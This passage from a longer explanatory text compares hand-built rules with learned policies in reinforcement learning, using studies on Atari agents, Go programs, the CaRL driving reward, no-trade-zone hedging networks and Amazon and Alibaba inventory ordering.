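In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much Atari agents depended on settings that people had tuned for those games. They built an A2C agent that learned or adapted these settings, then put the hand-tuned ones back one at a time. They trained each version of the agent on 57 games, with eight seeds per game.

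| Hand-tuned setting | Adaptive replacement | Which did better on Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Cut every reward to between −1 and 1 | Rescale values using the average and spread of recent returns | Hand-tuned, clearly |
| Use a fixed discount factor | Adjust the discount factor during training | Adaptive, slightly |
| Repeat every action four times | Choose how long to repeat each action | Hand-tuned, slightly |
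| Shrink the picture, remove its colour and combine four frames | Use the full picture and a network with memory | Adaptive |

Some of these settings are close to ordinary hyperparameters, but clipping rewards changes the goal. If one target is worth 10 points and another 1,000, both now count as 1, so the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly. Clipping worked well in most of the games even though it misrepresents their scoring rules. In a few, such as Centipede, it left the agent stuck with a poor policy.

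The agent adjusts the discount factor by checking on new experience whether a slightly different value would have improved its last update. In a small test with nine positions in a line, fixed values between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. An agent that started at 0.95, which was too high, learned to lower the value and did as well as an agent with the best fixed value.

When Hessel and colleagues removed discounting or reward scaling without replacing it, the agents did very poorly overall. The experiment therefore supports replacing these settings with ones learned from data, but not simply deleting them.

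The adaptive agent's main advantage appeared on 28 simulated control tasks, such as moving jointed bodies. The researchers trained it and the agent with the Atari settings from scratch on these tasks, without retuning them. On average, the adaptive agent did much better than the other and also better than an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, though it did worse than the tuned agent on a few of them. Reward clipping can't explain why the agent with the Atari settings did worse, because rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1. The researchers changed all the other settings together, so the test doesn't identify which one transferred badly.

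### Go without human games

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known example of removing human knowledge. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games and used hand-written features of the board. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaGo Zero also had a newer network design, so the match doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping the human games.

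A later program, AlphaZero, also stopped using the symmetries of the Go board. Hessel and colleagues point out that it played Go better than AlphaGo and could also learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

All of these programs had the exact rules of Go built in. DeepMind removed the advice about playing well but kept these rules, which specified the legal moves and how each move changed the board. That is why the programs could generate so many games.

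### Simple and elaborate rewards for driving

Driving agents often learn from elaborate rewards. Roach, a popular agent for the driving simulator CARLA, earns reward when its speed, position and direction match targets set by a simple rule-based planner. This gives the agent guidance at every moment, but it also rewards the agent for copying the planner's mistakes.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced this sum with a reward for making progress along the route:

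r = c × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Here c is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if the car follows the corresponding rule. A serious violation, such as a collision, ends the drive, and T also subtracts one point for collisions and for running red lights. The speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. A car that covers 0.2% of its route while driving 4 km/h too fast therefore earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

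A whole route earns at most 100 points, and a stationary car earns none. The Roach reward, by contrast, gave full marks for standing still at a red light, so some agents learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many of them later gave up this habit but still slowed down at green lights.

The researchers trained PPO agents with each reward and two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of steps the program averages for each network update. The scores below are averages over five seeds, out of 100, and combine the share of the route completed with deductions for violations.

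| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborate (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With small batches, the elaborate reward did better, as the second step of the bitter lesson would predict, but it failed almost completely with large ones. Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps makes training more likely to get stuck, in this case with the car barely moving but still earning reward for its position and direction.

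Another possible reason is that the agents were updated too few times, since a batch four times as large allows only a quarter as many updates from the same total experience. When training ended, the agents with the elaborate reward had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer, so longer training might have helped them. Comparing each reward at its better batch size gives 38 against 34, a difference within the spread of the results.

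Performance with the simple reward kept improving with scale. An agent with a wider view of the road scored 31 after 10 million steps and 64 after 300 million steps with larger batches. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but the gap between 22 and 64 reflects thirty times more experience and several other changes as well as the different reward. A rule-based planner still scored highest, at 73. It drove more slowly, knew in advance which kind of dangerous situation was coming, and had special rules for some of these situations.

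The simple reward also contains many hand-written rules. Six kinds of event end the drive, and five factors penalise problems such as discomfort and distance from the centre of the lane. Without the lane rule, the agent learned to drive but ignored the lane markings. As in Go, the researchers removed advice about how to do the task but kept a definition of good performance.

Adding rewards together sometimes works. In nuPlan, a second simulator based on recordings of real traffic, Jaeger and colleagues added up rewards for progress, safe distance, speed and comfort in the proportions that the official score uses. With other vehicles replaying their recorded movements, this raised the agent's score from 91.3 to 93.9, ahead of a rule-based planner's 92.8, though the agent also trained for twice as long. In CARLA, early tests with this kind of reward went badly because agents learned to stand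 still. Cars in nuPlan start at the human driver's speed, so agents are less likely to get stuck standing still.

### A no-trade zone for hedging options

In hedging, a built-in rule helped even though data were plentiful. A bank that sells a call option promises to pay the amount by which a share's price exceeds an agreed level on a future date. To limit its risk, the bank holds a fraction of a share for each option sold. The ideal fraction changes with the share price, and every adjustment costs money.

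Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021), in *No-Transaction Band Network*, trained a network to output a lower and an upper limit for this fraction. A fixed last step then sets the holding:

new holding = clamp(current holding, lower limit, upper limit)

If the limits are 0.45 and 0.60 and the bank holds 0.50, the bank doesn't trade. If it holds 0.40, it buys 0.05 to reach the lower limit. An ordinary network outputs the new holding directly, so it also has to learn how that holding should depend on the current one.

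The no-trade zone makes sense because a small error in the hedge adds very little risk, while even a small trade has a cost proportional to its size. The share price may also move back the next day, which would waste the trade. Imaki and colleagues prove that a policy of this form is optimal if trading costs are proportional to the amount traded and the option's payoff is smooth enough. The proof also assumes small costs and short intervals between trades. A call option's payoff has a kink at the agreed price, and the tests allowed only one trade a day, so the proof applies only approximately to the experiment.

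They compared the network with an ordinary one and with an older formula for the width of the zone. The formula is accurate when costs are very small. It makes the width grow with the cube root of the cost, so the cost has to be eight times higher for the width to double. All three methods hedged a 30-day option on simulated prices. The networks learned by following gradients through the simulated trades, which is more direct than trial and error.

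The table shows the amount that trading costs added to the price the bank had to charge, in cents for a $100 share. Lower is better.

| Cost of trading | Network with no-trade zone | Ordinary network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.09% | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.67% | 5.7 | 17.7 | 27.6 |

At the highest trading cost, the network with the zone learned not to hedge at all, so 5.7 cents is the price of accepting the risk. The ordinary network would have done much better by never trading. The over-trading agent with the fixed hedge in the Delft experiment had a similar problem. The ordinary network can stay out of the market only by cancelling a built-in starting hedge that changes every day, while the network with the zone only has to make its zone wide enough. A no-trade zone would probably have stopped the Delft agent's many small trades, but not its habit of holding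 large positions.

The network with the zone reached its best result in fewer than 100 rounds of training, each with 50,000 simulated price histories, while the ordinary network had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The zone also helped with a more complicated option that depends on the highest price of the month, although its results varied much more between seeds when costs were high. All the prices came from one standard model, so the tests don't show how the network would perform in a real market.

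### Known rules for ordering stock

Shops face a similar choice between a proven rule and a learned policy. The classical rule for ordering goods is to top up the stock to a fixed level y, which satisfies

F(y) = u / (u + o)

If missing a sale costs a shop $9 and having one unit left over costs it $1, the shop should have enough stock to meet demand nine times out of ten. If that takes 120 units and the shop has 45 left, it orders 75. This policy is provably the best if deliveries arrive at once, goods don't spoil and demand follows a stable pattern.

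In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) tested whether a network needs to be given the rule. They trained an ordinary network on 40,000 simulated products, with a single sales history for each. Its profit was within 0.5% of the best possible, even though it received only the last 32 sales figures and the best policy used the true distribution of demand. The network also learned the rule, ordering almost exactly one unit less for each extra unit in stock.

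A rule can stop being optimal when the problem changes. With two suppliers, one fast and one cheap, a similar top-up rule is optimal if the cheap supplier takes just one period longer and customers are willing to wait. Maggiar and colleagues tested the rule with customers who don't wait and longer delivery times from the cheap supplier. The rule earned 0.35% more than the network when delivery took four periods, but the network earned 1.68% more when it took nine, even though the rule still had the advantage of using the true distribution of demand.

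The networks were less reliable in situations that were rare in training. For some products, they ordered more when they already had more stock, which the best policy never does. Maggiar and colleagues therefore propose a "structure-informed" network, which also learns from mathematically proven properties. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepStock* that the network loses reward when it violates one of these properties. In a small example with realistic demand, this approach made the policy more robust on new data.

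Xie and colleagues, who developed an ordering system with the online retailer Alibaba, put the rule into an action translator instead:

order = max(target − stock, 0)

The network outputs a target stock level, and the translator subtracts the current stock, including goods on their way, to get the order. Since the network also receives the stock level as an input, it can still produce any order. With 380 units in stock, for example, it can order 200 by setting a target of 580. The translator therefore excludes no policy and only makes sensible ones easier to find, unlike the Delft hedge, which no network output could override. A second rule multiplies the network's outputs by past and forecast sales, so one network can handle products that sell 10 or 10,000 units a week.

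Alibaba tested the rules on 5,000 products, using sales from a later period than the training data. The table compares each version with DDPG using both rules, and a positive number means the version did worse. The simulator method calculates gradients through a simulation of the whole sales history and needs no critic.

| Learning method | Built-in rules | Days out of stock (percentage points) | Average time in stock (days) |
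|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | None | +10.1 | +6.1 |
| DDPG | Top-up rule | +6.0 | +6.5 |
| DDPG | Sales rule | +4.4 | −0.4 |
| Simulator method | None | +2.1 | −1.3 |
| Simulator method | Top-up rule | +2.2 | −2.8 |
| Simulator method | Both | +1.9 | +0.2 |

Alibaba considers one percentage point in the first measure worth about two days in the second. By that standard, the two rules together improved DDPG by the equivalent of 26 days. The top-up rule improved the simulator method by only about one day, and using both rules made it slightly worse. In simulations, the top-up rule kept stock within a narrower range, so DDPG's critic trained on similar situations more often and learned their value faster.

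Part of the benefit is that the agent needs less tuning. Each version in the table had only ten attempts at finding good settings, each taking about a day. In one simulated test, PPO without the top-up rule needed 32 combinations of settings to overtake the simulator method, while PPO with the rule needed seven.

By October 2025, the system was managing orders for all products that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall. During a large rollout that April, the average time in stock was one day shorter for imported goods and two days shorter for domestic ones than in a simulation of the previous system. Shortages showed no clear change. In an earlier pilot, the average time in stock fell by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, which might have improved anyway. Neither result isolates the effect of the rules, because the new system differed from the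 old one in many other ways.

### Truth, data, change and the cost of errors

| Case | Is the built-in knowledge true of the best policy? | Training data | Do conditions change after training? | Cost of errors while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari settings | Not in general | 200 million frames per game | No | None |
| Human games in Go | Not in general | Unlimited self-play | No | None |
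| Elaborate driving reward | No, the planner makes mistakes | 10 million steps | Little | None |
| No-trade zone | Approximately | 50 million price histories | No | None |
| Top-up rule at Alibaba | Only in simple cases, but the network can override it | 50,000 histories of 90 days | Yes | None |

Removing knowledge worked best where the advice was imperfect and experience was plentiful, so we can't tell from these cases which mattered more. The no-trade zone helped even with millions of price histories to learn from, which suggests that a rule's accuracy matters separately from the amount of experience. But a rule can help without being accurate, since clipping rewards distorted the goal of many Atari games and still raised scores.

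The Amazon test with two suppliers comes closest to separating these factors, because it made the rule less accurate without changing the amount of data. However, it compared a fixed rule with an unconstrained network. A better test would train the same network with and without a rule on several amounts of data. The bias–variance theorem of Cheng and colleagues suggests that a rule's steadying effect should matter less as data accumulate, while any error in the rule remains.

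These studies provide almost no evidence about damaging errors, because every agent learned from simulations or recorded data. On a real robot or in a live market, a rule may be worth keeping because it prevents damage during training, even if it slightly lowers the final score.

Changing conditions can affect a rule's numbers more than its form. Alibaba aims to retrain its network about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, which updates the target stock levels but keeps the top-up formula. The Delft translator also held the hedge ratio fixed, so retraining the network would not have updated it.
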